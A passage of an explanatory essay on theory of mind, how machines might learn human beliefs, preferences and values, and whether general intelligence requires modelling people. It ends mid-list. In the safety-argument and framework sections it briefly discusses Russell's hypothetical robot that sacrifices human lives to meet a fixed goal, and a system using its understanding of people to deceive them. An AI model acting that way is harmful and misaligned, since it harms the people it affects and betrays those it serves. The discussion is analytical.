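# Learning human beliefs, preferences and values as a requirement for general intelligence

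## Beliefs, preferences and values as things a machine can represent

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and use them to predict that person's behaviour. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman searches through her purse, and an onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse.

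Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken an interest in machines that can learn human beliefs, preferences and values for two reasons. Some think that a machine without this ability could never be generally intelligent, meaning able to handle roughly the range of problems that people handle. Others want machines that do what people want, which requires the machines to find out what people want. Both groups borrow terms from psychology and the mathematics of decision-making, but they do not always mean the same thing by them, and "value" causes the most confusion.

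### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called a system of inferences about mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.

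Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered other explanations. Sarah had climbed on and reached for things herself, so she might simply have completed a familiar sequence. Or she might have imagined herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They conceded that this experiment could not decide between the explanations. Most later tests have the same problem, because a correct answer shows that the subject can predict but not how it does so.

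A good test of whether someone can represent another person's beliefs needs a false belief. If Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the cupboard, anyone who knows where the chocolate is can predict where he will go without considering what he believes. In a test that Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983, a child watches chocolate go into one cupboard and then, while Maxi is away, sees his mother move it to another. The child then has to point to where Maxi will look. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases.

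Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the story in 1985 into what most people now call the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has distinguished where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is. Leslie (1994), citing numerous studies, wrote that children can do this by about age four.

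Passing a false-belief test may not show that a child understands false beliefs. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on work by the psychologist William Fabricius, who added a third box that never holds the chocolate. Young children then split their answers evenly between the two empty boxes, as one would expect if they reason only that someone who missed the move will go to the wrong place. With two boxes there is only one wrong place, so this cruder rule gives the right answer. Fabricius concluded that the two-box version does not test theory of mind at all. If he is right, giving the same stories to a machine may not test it either.

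Researchers also dispute whether infants understand false belief. Some experiments that track where babies look seemed to show this understanding at 15 months. The November 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a study across many laboratories that tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows something and a person who does not. The 703 adults looked ahead to the place that fitted what the person knew. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although they did anticipate actions from goals.

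### Theory, simulation or module

Psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. According to theory-theory, people have an implicit theory of how minds work. It contains concepts like belief and desire and rough laws that connect them, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. In one version, children build this theory from evidence, much as scientists do, and add the concept of false belief at around age four.

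According to simulation theory, people understand others mainly by using their own minds as a model, rather than by applying a theory. A person pretends to have someone else's beliefs and desires, uses their own decision-making to see what follows, and attributes the result to the other person. The "empathy" explanation of Sarah's choices is closely related. Premack and Woodruff saw that at least its simplest form could be tested, because if Sarah was only predicting what she herself would do, her choices should not depend on who the actor was.

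Leslie defended a third view, modular theory, in which people are born with a specialised mechanism for understanding other minds, which can be damaged while the rest of the mind stays intact. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) lists this as a separate approach, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it under theory-theory because the module may contain a theory.

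The best-known evidence for a module comes from autism. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022), a review, reports that autistic children have difficulty with false-belief tasks, and that in those with high general ability the difficulty is often independent of IQ. Other findings point towards learning. Deaf children with hearing parents cannot overhear talk about thoughts and feelings, and they often reach milestones in adolescence that hearing children reach before school, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Adults have a distinctive brain network for thinking about minds, which is not apparent in infants and emerges over childhood.

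These findings are hard to reconcile with a mechanism that is complete at birth. They do not rule out one that needs the right surroundings to develop, or one that children learn from their culture as they learn to read, as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed. So a mind could develop a specialised mechanism that is not innate and that nobody designed. Cuzzolin thinks neuroscience cannot yet give strong guidance on how to build the ability into a machine.

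### Ben and the can

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a supermarket shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. This example is enough to distinguish the main concepts.

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and it may be false. A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may have read the label correctly and prefer anchovies to tuna, or he may have mistaken the can for tuna and prefer tuna to anchovies. An onlooker would see the same action in either case, but only in the first would Ben have what he wanted when he opened the can at home, or when a helpful machine that had watched him shop ordered a dozen more.

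A value is what a person cares about and would cite as a reason for a preference. Suppose Ben prefers tuna to anchovies because he is cooking for a friend who can't stand anchovies, and he wants the friend to enjoy the meal. Someone who knows this can predict much that the ranking alone leaves open. For example, Ben might happily buy anchovies if the friend cancels. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a contrast between thin and thick concepts. A preference is thin because it orders two options without giving a reason. Values such as health, beauty or helpfulness are thick because they both describe and evaluate a thing, and people construct their preferences from them.

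A choice can also reflect things other than values. Ben may have grabbed the can because it stood at eye level or because of an advertisement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives this as its main objection to working with preferences alone, since they combine values with every other influence on a choice.

Much of the literature does not distinguish values from preferences. De Font-Reaulx tells readers they may swap "value" for "desire" or "preference". A 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably to describe what a machine should match. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in.

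Those percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, all of which train models on human preference judgements, so heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, even if the true percentages were half as high, a reader could not assume that "learning human values" means anything more than learning which of two options people pick.

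### From mind to behaviour and back

A machine needs Ben's case in a form it can compute with. The usual form comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where Ben is standing, what each can contains and what is in his basket. An action is something he can do there, such as taking a can or reading a label. A policy specifies what an agent does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. For the Ben who wants tuna, it might assign 10 to a tuna supper and 2 to an anchovy supper.

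In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Standing in the checkout queue brings Ben no reward, but it has high value in this sense because supper follows. This kind of value has little to do with the reasons Ben would give for wanting tuna. De Font-Reaulx warns researchers against the related confusion of treating everything a person chooses as rewarding in itself, when people choose many things only for what they lead to.

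In these models, a belief is a probability distribution over states of the world. If Ben has misread the label on the can of anchovies, he might think there is a 95% chance that it holds tuna and a 5% chance that it holds anchovies. The expected reward of taking it is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. If he is also wrong about the can beside it, which does hold tuna, and gives it only a 5% chance of being tuna, its expected reward is 2.4, so he takes the first can and gets anchovies.

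The Ben who reads labels correctly and likes anchovies has rewards of 10 for anchovies and 2 for tuna. He is 95% sure that the first can holds anchovies and the second holds tuna. His expected rewards are again 9.6 for the first can and 2.4 for the second, so he follows the same policy as the other Ben even though their beliefs and preferences differ.

That calculation goes from a mind to behaviour, and an observer has to run it backwards. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, describes both directions. To predict what someone will do, the observer guesses their beliefs and desires and works out which actions would follow. To infer what is in their mind, the observer tries many such guesses and gives more weight to those that would have led to the actions seen. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires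 and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that infers beliefs, desires and percepts (what the person has been able to see) from how someone moves around a space. The model has to infer all three together because a change in one can make up for a change in another, as with the two Bens.

Information from elsewhere can break the tie. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the likelier explanation.

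The mathematical terms match mental states less closely than they seem to. Jara-Ettinger points out that researchers have interpreted the reward function as a person's goals, their desires, or their intentions in a particular context. A probability distribution over every possible state of the world also covers far more than people attribute to each other. For example, someone watching another person act doesn't usually consider whether that person knows the speed of sound.

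### Three claims

Arguments about machines and theory of mind tend to run together three claims:

1. General intelligence needs the ability to model people.
2. The ability to model people needs dedicated structures, meaning parts of a system that its builders designed to represent mental states or values. The alternative is that the ability arises from general training.
3. A system with the ability to model people will act on human values.

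Each claim can be true without the others. A machine might need to model people to be generally intelligent, yet learn to do so from general training, much as children learn it from watching and listening according to theory-theory. Claim 1 would then be true and claim 2 false.

Conversely, a system that proves theorems and designs drugs might count as generally intelligent even if it misreads everyone it deals with, and it might still need a special part to understand them. Whether it counts depends on what general intelligence means, and Cuzzolin notes that the concept still lacks a proper formal definition. Langley and colleagues defend a weaker claim than claim 1. They call the ability to infer mental states a prerequisite for bringing AI into society, where a driverless car has to anticipate pedestrians. A machine could need the ability for that purpose even if intelligence doesn't require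 it.

Claim 3 is about what a system does with its understanding. It could be true even if claims 1 and 2 were both false, if any machine that understands people also comes to serve them. Human beings offer little support for this idea. In Wimmer and Perner's study, the stories continued after children were asked where the character would look. Some children then heard that he wanted to mislead a rival about the object's location, and others that he wanted to inform a friend. According to the abstract on PsychTable, children who had understood his false belief correctly worked out what he would say 85% of the time. They used the same understanding of belief to work out that he would send the rival to the place where he thought the object was not, and the friend to the place where he thought it was.

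Work on learning values often takes claim 3 for granted. For example, De Font-Reaulx assumes for the sake of argument that the machine's goal is to maximise whatever it has learned about a person's values. This is a fair simplification in a paper about how the learning could work, but it doesn't explain how to give a machine that goal.

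## The arguments that general intelligence requires a model of people

Friedlander and Franklin (2008), who worked on LIDA, a computational model of cognition, wrote that any system meant to achieve artificial general intelligence "must be capable of a theory of mind" and must use it when choosing its actions. According to Cuzzolin, Howard Schneider takes the same position in a 2025 paper, *Theory of Mind as a Core Component of Artificial General Intelligence*.

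Three arguments could support this view. A fourth, about safety, often appears beside them, but it has a different kind of conclusion.

### Acting among people

The most common argument is that machines will have to work among people:

1. A generally intelligent system can manage roughly the range of tasks that people manage.
2. Success at many of those tasks depends on what other people will do.
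3. No system can predict people well enough for all of these tasks without attributing mental states to them.
4. So a generally intelligent system can attribute mental states.

Besides driverless cars, Langley and colleagues give examples from healthcare, including surgical robots and the treatment of depression and dementia. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) call the ability to attribute mental states "essential for predicting behavior".

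The second premise is plausible, but a task can include other agents without testing whether they are understood. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes a test in which an agent moves between cells, and two special agents, Good and Evil, leave a trail of rewards. The researchers wanted to know whether adding agents always makes such environments harder, or only when the added agents are intelligent. Agents that share a cell split its reward, so even a crowd moving at random, with no beliefs to work out, could lower the score of the agent under test.

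The third premise is more doubtful. Much of what people do is regular enough to predict without modeling what they believe or want. For example, a car can often predict where a pedestrian will be in one second from the pedestrian's position and speed alone. Cuzzolin accepts that pattern recognition can predict such trajectories, but objects that it cannot explain why people do what they do. He considers explanation the most important reason for a machine to have a theory of mind.

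Explanation matters most when the aim is to change what someone does. Suppose a patient keeps skipping her pills. She may dislike the side effects, or she may wrongly believe that she has recovered. Her record of missed doses predicts more missed doses in either case, but a doctor should adjust the prescription in the first case and correct the mistake in the second. Treating, teaching and persuading people all involve choices like this, while moving out of their way usually doesn't.

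The argument therefore works better for some tasks than for others. Its conclusion still follows if a generally intelligent system must be able to do the harder tasks, which depends on the first premise.

### Rare situations

Cuzzolin also argues that theory of mind could help machines with the "long tail", the many situations that each occur too rarely to provide much data. When someone does something new to an observer, a system that predicts from similar past cases will have few to use. Beliefs and desires can still explain the action, because familiar ones can combine in unfamiliar ways. On this argument, a system that must cope with rare situations needs to represent beliefs and desires.

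A system could predict people's behavior from fewer examples if it represented their aims and beliefs separately. As a simplified case, suppose people can have any of 20 aims and any of 20 beliefs about their surroundings, which makes 400 combinations. A system that only matched new cases to past ones would need examples of nearly all 400. A system that represented aims and beliefs separately would need to learn only 40 items and a rule for combining them, and could then predict combinations it had never seen. For example, it could predict that a man might run into traffic after his hat if it knew that people chase things they want to keep and that people looking at one thing overlook others. This advantage depends on having a rule that works for every combination, and real people may not follow one so neatly.

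Brenden Lake and colleagues made a related argument in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They count intuitive psychology, the everyday understanding of other people's goals and beliefs, among the abilities that let people learn quickly. In the video game Frostbite, for example, someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that the birds are dangerous without ever seeing one do any harm, while a learner that ignored the expert's reasons would have to hit some birds to find this out.

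Cuzzolin raises a difficulty with his own argument. If people build their theory of mind from observation, it isn't clear how the theory can make up for a lack of observations. An innate theory would solve the problem, as would one that programmers gave to the machine, but otherwise the theory itself has to come from evidence.

The calculation suggests an answer, since common cases can provide evidence about rare ones. But a general learner could find and use the same regularities without being told to look for beliefs and desires. A system with vastly more data than any person might also have seen enough examples of most rare cases. The argument shows that modelling minds is an efficient way to predict people, but it establishes a requirement only if general intelligence includes learning from about as little data as people need.

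### Incomplete instructions

People rarely say everything they mean. Ben might still think his can of anchovies contains tuna when he asks a household machine to order more of the same. To order what he wants, the machine has to work out what he believes is in the can.

The argument from such cases has three premises: ordinary instructions leave gaps; filling the gaps requires inferring what the speaker meant, and so what the speaker believes and wants; and a generally intelligent system can carry out ordinary instructions. If all three are true, a generally intelligent system can infer what a speaker believes and wants.

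Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield develop the first premise in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares setting a machine's goal to writing a contract. No contract covers everything that could happen, and people rely on culture and law to supply the missing terms. A worker who has agreed to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill these gaps the way people do.

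The second premise is too strong, because many gaps can be filled without considering the speaker's mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was ..." in a reading test. A reader who knows how objects fit inside each other can tell that "it" is the trophy. Avoiding the vase does take some knowledge of people, but only the general fact that they don't like others to break their things, which a designer could write down as a rule.

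Ben's request is harder because the right answer depends on a mistake that only Ben is making. The machine could ask him what he means. Cuzzolin includes this kind of active learning among his principles for a machine theory of mind, and gives the example of a friend tapping nervously on a table, who may be bored with the conversation or worried about something. A few cautious questions can settle which. But the machine must notice that Ben might mean tuna before it can ask a useful question.

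This argument gives good reason to think that an assistant needs some ability to model people, but weaker reason to think that intelligence in general requires it. A system could be very capable even if it received every problem in a formal language that leaves nothing out, or took no instructions at all. Whether it would be *generally* intelligent if it couldn't follow an ordinary request again depends on what "general intelligence" includes.

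### The safety argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should learn what people want because it would be dangerous to build powerful machines that don't. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which people give a machine a fixed goal and success means getting better at achieving it. One can set out his argument like this:

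1. A highly capable machine with a fixed goal will sacrifice things the goal leaves out when doing so helps it achieve the goal.
2. People cannot reliably write down a goal that leaves out nothing they care about.
3. So highly capable machines with fixed goals are dangerous.
4. So people should build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them.

Russell illustrates the danger with a geoengineering robot that makes the oceans less acidic by a method that asphyxiates humanity. He proposes three principles for avoiding such outcomes. They are guidance for developers, rather than rules to write into a machine's code:

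1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so the word covers values too. "Behaviour" includes any choice between options. The second principle requires the machine to give every logically possible preference a nonzero probability, because a machine that starts by giving a preference zero probability could never come to believe that people have it, whatever they did. The formal version of these principles is a game in which the machine's rewards are the same as a person's, but the machine doesn't know at the start what they are.

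Even if Russell's argument is sound, it doesn't show that intelligence requires learning human preferences. Its conclusion is about what people should build, and its first premise assumes that a machine can be highly capable without acting on human preferences, since otherwise there would be no danger. The argument also doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anyone. The robot might know that people want to breathe and still carry on, because its goal doesn't include their breathing.

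Two critics of the book rejected that assumption. The ethicist David Leslie, reviewing it in *Nature*, saw no intelligence in a robot that behaved like this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would restrain an intelligent machine, which would make Russell's robot impossible.

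Mitchell holds both that general intelligence requires an understanding of what people value and that a system with this understanding will respect those values. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since people also use their understanding of others to mislead them. The behavior of language models is also evidence on whether machines can understand values without being motivated to respect them.

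Other researchers, such as Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), treat alignment as separate from intelligence. Their survey, *How Far Are We From AGI*, divides the mind of a future AGI into perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition, and presents alignment as a way to make the system meet people's constraints and expectations.

### How two frameworks for AGI count theory of mind

In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers tried to make "general intelligence" measurable, and each had to decide where theory of mind belonged.

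Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of an AGI score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

Theory of mind contributes 2% of the total score, as part of on-the-spot reasoning, compared with 4% for induction, the discovery of underlying rules. In one sample theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the test-taker has to say whether she is likely to know. To earn the 2%, a system must score at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, two collections of theory-of-mind questions. Hendrycks and colleagues give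 both figures as human level. They gave GPT-4 nothing for theory of mind and 27% in total, and GPT-5 the full 2% and 57% in total.

The framework therefore requires theory of mind for a full score but gives it little weight, since a system without it could still score 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can be misleading, because a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory. They recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities, and they say that other weights could be reasonable.

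The 2% leaves out some social abilities that the framework counts elsewhere: cognitive empathy under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under image captioning, and applying a user's preferences consistently over time under long-term memory. Long-term memory is a reasonable category for preferences the user has stated, since the system only has to remember and follow them, but this doesn't test whether the system can infer unstated preferences.

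A system must meet both thresholds to earn the 2%, but meeting them may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues generally treat datasets this way, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a system has trained on similar ones. Fabricius's results with a third box support the same caution, since children can pass a familiar test by a cruder method than the one it is meant to measure.

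The second framework, from Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties. Eight, such as memory and reasoning, are basic. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several faculties. Social cognition includes reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation.

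Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the share of people a system outperforms on each faculty. They don't combine these results into a single score, so the results would show the weakness of a system that outperformed 99% of people at reasoning but only 10% at social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

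The framework by Burnell and colleagues covers what a system can do and deliberately leaves open how it does it, so it does not support the claim that modelling people needs dedicated structures. It classes alignment with human values as a propensity, meaning something a system tends to do, along with willingness to take risks, and does not count acting on those values as part of intelligence. Its list of social skills includes deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful. A system could therefore score highly for social cognition partly by being good at misleading people.

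### Learning about people without being told to

One objection is that a machine needs no special knowledge of minds, because people are just part of the environment and a good enough learner will learn to deal with them. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. On their account, an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to get more reward should eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly demands, including social intelligence.

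Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to prefer this approach. Sutton argues that methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem tend to lose eventually to general methods that use more computing power. He says researchers should stop looking for simple models of things such as "multiple agents" to build into machines, because the outside world is too complex.

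Both works are better objections to dedicated structures than to the claim that general intelligence requires a theory of mind. If Silver and colleagues are right, an agent that lives among people and earns its rewards by dealing with them will learn to model them. This ability would then be a normal result of general intelligence in such an environment, even though nobody designed it.

*Reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that a single reward principle is too narrow to account for social behaviour, culture or language. It compares the principle to behaviourism and to the economists' model of people as self-interested calculators. It also argues that the principle doesn't explain why social tools evolve, what shapes them, or why they differ. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on reward would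 fail to understand people, since a method can produce an ability without explaining it.

A defender of the objection could go further and say that the learner might predict people well without representing beliefs at all, which is possible in a narrow set of situations but much harder to imagine in a wide one. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, whoever moves it, wherever it goes and whether or not he is watching, a system has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where it was when Maxi last had information about it. The second record in effect represents Maxi's belief, whatever form it takes inside the system.

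### High ability with little social understanding

Another objection is that someone can be outstanding at mathematics or science without understanding people well, because the validity of a proof does not depend on what anyone believes about it, and molecules have no intentions to infer.

Research on human development offers some support for the idea that theory of mind is independent of other cognitive functions, according to Langley and colleagues. They cite evidence that autistic people's difficulties with theory of mind are often independent of IQ, and that, conversely, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder often have trouble with attention and with executive functions such as planning, yet have intact theory of mind.

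The independence is probably only partial. The same review reports that theory of mind develops in close connection with language and, to some extent, with executive function. The evidence also concerns people who have difficulty with theory of mind, not people who lack it entirely. In one study it describes, autistic children correctly judged which of two other children was morally nice and which was naughty, so they evidently understood something about them. Unlike non-autistic children, however, they didn't change how much they cooperated with each.

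Still, this evidence counts against any version of the requirement that demands typical human performance. A brilliant chemist who often misjudges what colleagues are thinking is generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, and a requirement that excludes a machine for making the same mistakes would also exclude the chemist.

Defenders can reply that research is social, since scientists have to work out what a colleague meant by an ambiguous result, what a reader already knows, and whether a rival's claim is sincere. But this shows only that a scientist who works with others needs some social understanding. A machine that receives well-defined problems and returns checkable answers could leave that work to people. It might be very useful and still not be general, if "general" means able to do a scientist's whole job.

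### Whether the requirement comes from the definition

The arguments about ordinary tasks, rare situations and instructions all depend partly on what general intelligence includes, so one could object that the requirement is true by definition. If an AGI must match a well-educated adult, and well-educated adults have a theory of mind, then an AGI must have one too. The same reasoning would make almost any human ability a requirement, including some that few people would consider necessary for intelligence. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give 1% of their score to rhythm, which includes keeping a beat, and 3% to the quality of a system's synthesised voice, which is more than they give to theory of mind.

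Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for artificial systems, and they expect these systems to have abilities that people lack.

A definition of general intelligence could also require more than performance. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) attribute the continuing debate about AGI to two different goals, replicating human-like performance and replicating human-like cognitive processes. They favour the second. A machine that predicted people perfectly would meet a performance standard, but it could still fail theirs if its cognitive processes were not human-like.

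Even social intelligence on its own has no neutral measure. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines it as the average reward an agent earns among other agents, with weights for the kinds of agents it meets, the environments they share and the positions it occupies in them. Somebody has to choose these weights, and the choice can change an agent's score a great deal, because an agent that does well among simple opponents may do badly among cunning ones.

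The best reply is that the choice of a human standard isn't arbitrary, because most of the tasks that people want machines to do are in what Cuzzolin calls "a world made by humans for humans". It would be hard for a machine to run a school without understanding people, though a machine that only mined an uninhabited asteroid might not need to understand them.

This makes the requirement depend on where a system has to succeed. It also turns part of a dispute about words into an empirical question, because experiments could measure how much worse machines do at real tasks when they understand people poorly. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to struggle in complex interactions with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate the connection. They also report large gaps in existing tests of social cognition.

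## Architectures with separate parts for other minds and for values

Several research groups have designed machines in which some parts represent what people believe and want, and separate parts hold the machine's own values. Those values determine what the machine does when nobody has given it a task. A machine could have either kind of part without the other. For example, it could know that Ben wants tuna without being inclined to get him any, or value a tidy kitchen without knowing anything about what the people cooking in it believe.

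### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a program

The most literal approach is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which computer scientists developed from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. The agent's beliefs are a list of statements it takes to be true. Its desires are states it wants to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to, each with a plan. In a repeating loop, the agent updates its beliefs from what it senses, chooses a desire it can act on, takes a suitable plan from a library a programmer wrote, and follows it until the plan succeeds or no longer makes sense. Cuzzolin lists several programming languages for such agents, including Jack, Jadex and 2APL.

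A BDI version of Ben would believe that the first can holds tuna, desire a tuna supper and intend to buy the first can. To model him, another BDI agent would need a second set of entries for Ben and a way to make predictions from them. It could apply rules, as in theory-theory, such as the rule that shoppers take cans they believe hold what they want. Or it could run Ben's entries through its own procedure for choosing plans, as in simulation theory. According to Cuzzolin, some virtual agents do both, using rules for social norms and simulation for other characters' beliefs and goals.

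Anyone can read such an agent's entries and see why it expects Ben to take the can. But a programmer has to supply the plans and rules, and the loop doesn't specify how the agent finds out what Ben believes.

LIDA, the model that Friedlander and Franklin used to explain theory of mind, also runs in a loop. The agent interprets what it senses, different contents compete for its attention, the winning content becomes available to the rest of the system, and the agent selects an action. Friedlander and Franklin place theory of mind within this cycle, so an intention the agent attributes to someone else can affect what it does next. They worked through an example from an experiment with monkeys and suggested how to write such a program, but tested neither the explanation nor the design. Howard Schneider's Causal Cognitive Architecture, also inspired by the brain, represents the world in what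 he calls navigation maps.

### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, avoided writing rules about minds and had a neural network learn to model other agents from scratch. Their system, ToMnet, watches simple software agents move around a grid of squares to collect objects, and predicts what each agent will do. It consists of three smaller networks:

- The character network reads records of what an agent did in earlier episodes. It turns each record into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to make a summary of the agent.
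- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the summary of its character, and produces a second list of numbers.
- The prediction network takes both lists and the current layout of the grid. It outputs the probability of each possible next move, the object the agent will probably take, and the squares where it will probably spend its time.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three networks together to predict accurately. They decided only which records each network received, and nothing required the mental-state network, despite its name, to represent beliefs.

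In one experiment, each agent had a favourite among four objects, but a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty for each step and so usually went to the nearest object. ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds of agent after a single episode. It predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way for a distant object would do so again from anywhere on a new grid, and that one that had taken the nearest object would again take something nearby.

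The false-belief experiment resembled the story of Maxi's chocolate. Each agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and it had to reach a star before collecting its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. The agent changed course if it saw the swap and otherwise carried on towards the object's old location.

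ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, so it always included the swap. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones. It correctly predicted that agents would react to swaps they could see and mostly ignore swaps they couldn't, although it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The results were much the same when the training data contained no swaps.

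A simpler rule, that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move, could explain some of this. But in a further experiment the agents had different fields of view, and ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions, so the rule would need a different distance for each agent.

ToMnet's predictions were best when it had separate networks for character and mental state, but this doesn't show that two networks do better than one network that receives everything. Each network was the only one that received its particular records, so removing it also removed information. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a system can learn that agents act on false beliefs simply by observing competent agents with a limited view, and wrote that "we should not attribute this cognitive ability to a special feature" of the architecture.

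Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of their model to predict where the agents believed objects were. This required the agents to report their beliefs during training, which people rarely do in such detail. They did not expect the method to scale in that form, partly because nobody can predict another person's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

Later systems kept the division into three networks. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers an agent's social network from its past interactions and uses it to predict whom the agent will turn to for support. Another successor, Trait-ToM, represents an agent's character by temporarily changing the neural network's connections.

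### Cuzzolin's definition and meta-model

Cuzzolin argues that researchers have produced only partial solutions because they chose a technique before defining the problem. His own definition uses two functions:

f: classes of agents → models

m: situations → insights

The first function, f, takes an agent or a class of agents and returns a model, m. The second function is m itself, which takes a situation and returns "insights", a term that covers predicted actions, intentions, thoughts and emotions. If the agent is Ben and the situation is a supermarket, f returns a model of Ben, and that model might predict that he will take the first can and infer that he believes it holds tuna. ToMnet roughly fits this pattern, since its character network summarises an agent and its other two networks apply the summary to a new situation.

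Classes of agents let an observer start with a stereotype. A driverless car has no time to get to know a pedestrian, so it can apply a general model of pedestrians. An observer that often meets the same person can build a model of that individual. Cuzzolin thinks theory of mind requires lifelong learning, so the function f also changes over time.

Cuzzolin's meta-model describes how to build systems that would satisfy this definition. The observer first simulates others using its own decision-making, then adapts the simulation to particular people or groups. It also forms hypotheses and gathers evidence to test them. Cuzzolin suggests assembling the simulations from reusable neural modules, since searching for a new network for every person would take too much computation. Four signals would guide learning: how accurate the predictions are, how much reward the observer gets from its interactions,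 whether its hypotheses survive testing, and how uncertain its insights remain. The observer would balance these against all its other goals, as people mostly try to understand each other while doing something else.

Cuzzolin leaves the implementation to future work. He says the meta-model is general enough to include BDI agents, Bayesian models and large language models as special cases. This makes it useful for comparing systems, but a system could satisfy the definition without any part designed to understand minds.

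### The (C, U, V) framework

He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, give values a part of their own. They describe an agent at any moment as a point in a space with three components:

- C is the cognitive architecture, meaning the modules of the agent's mind and the connections between them.
- U is the set of "potential functions", or skills, such as recognising objects, using language and planning movements.
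- V is the set of value functions. Each dimension of V corresponds to a need or concern, such as health, wealth or peace.

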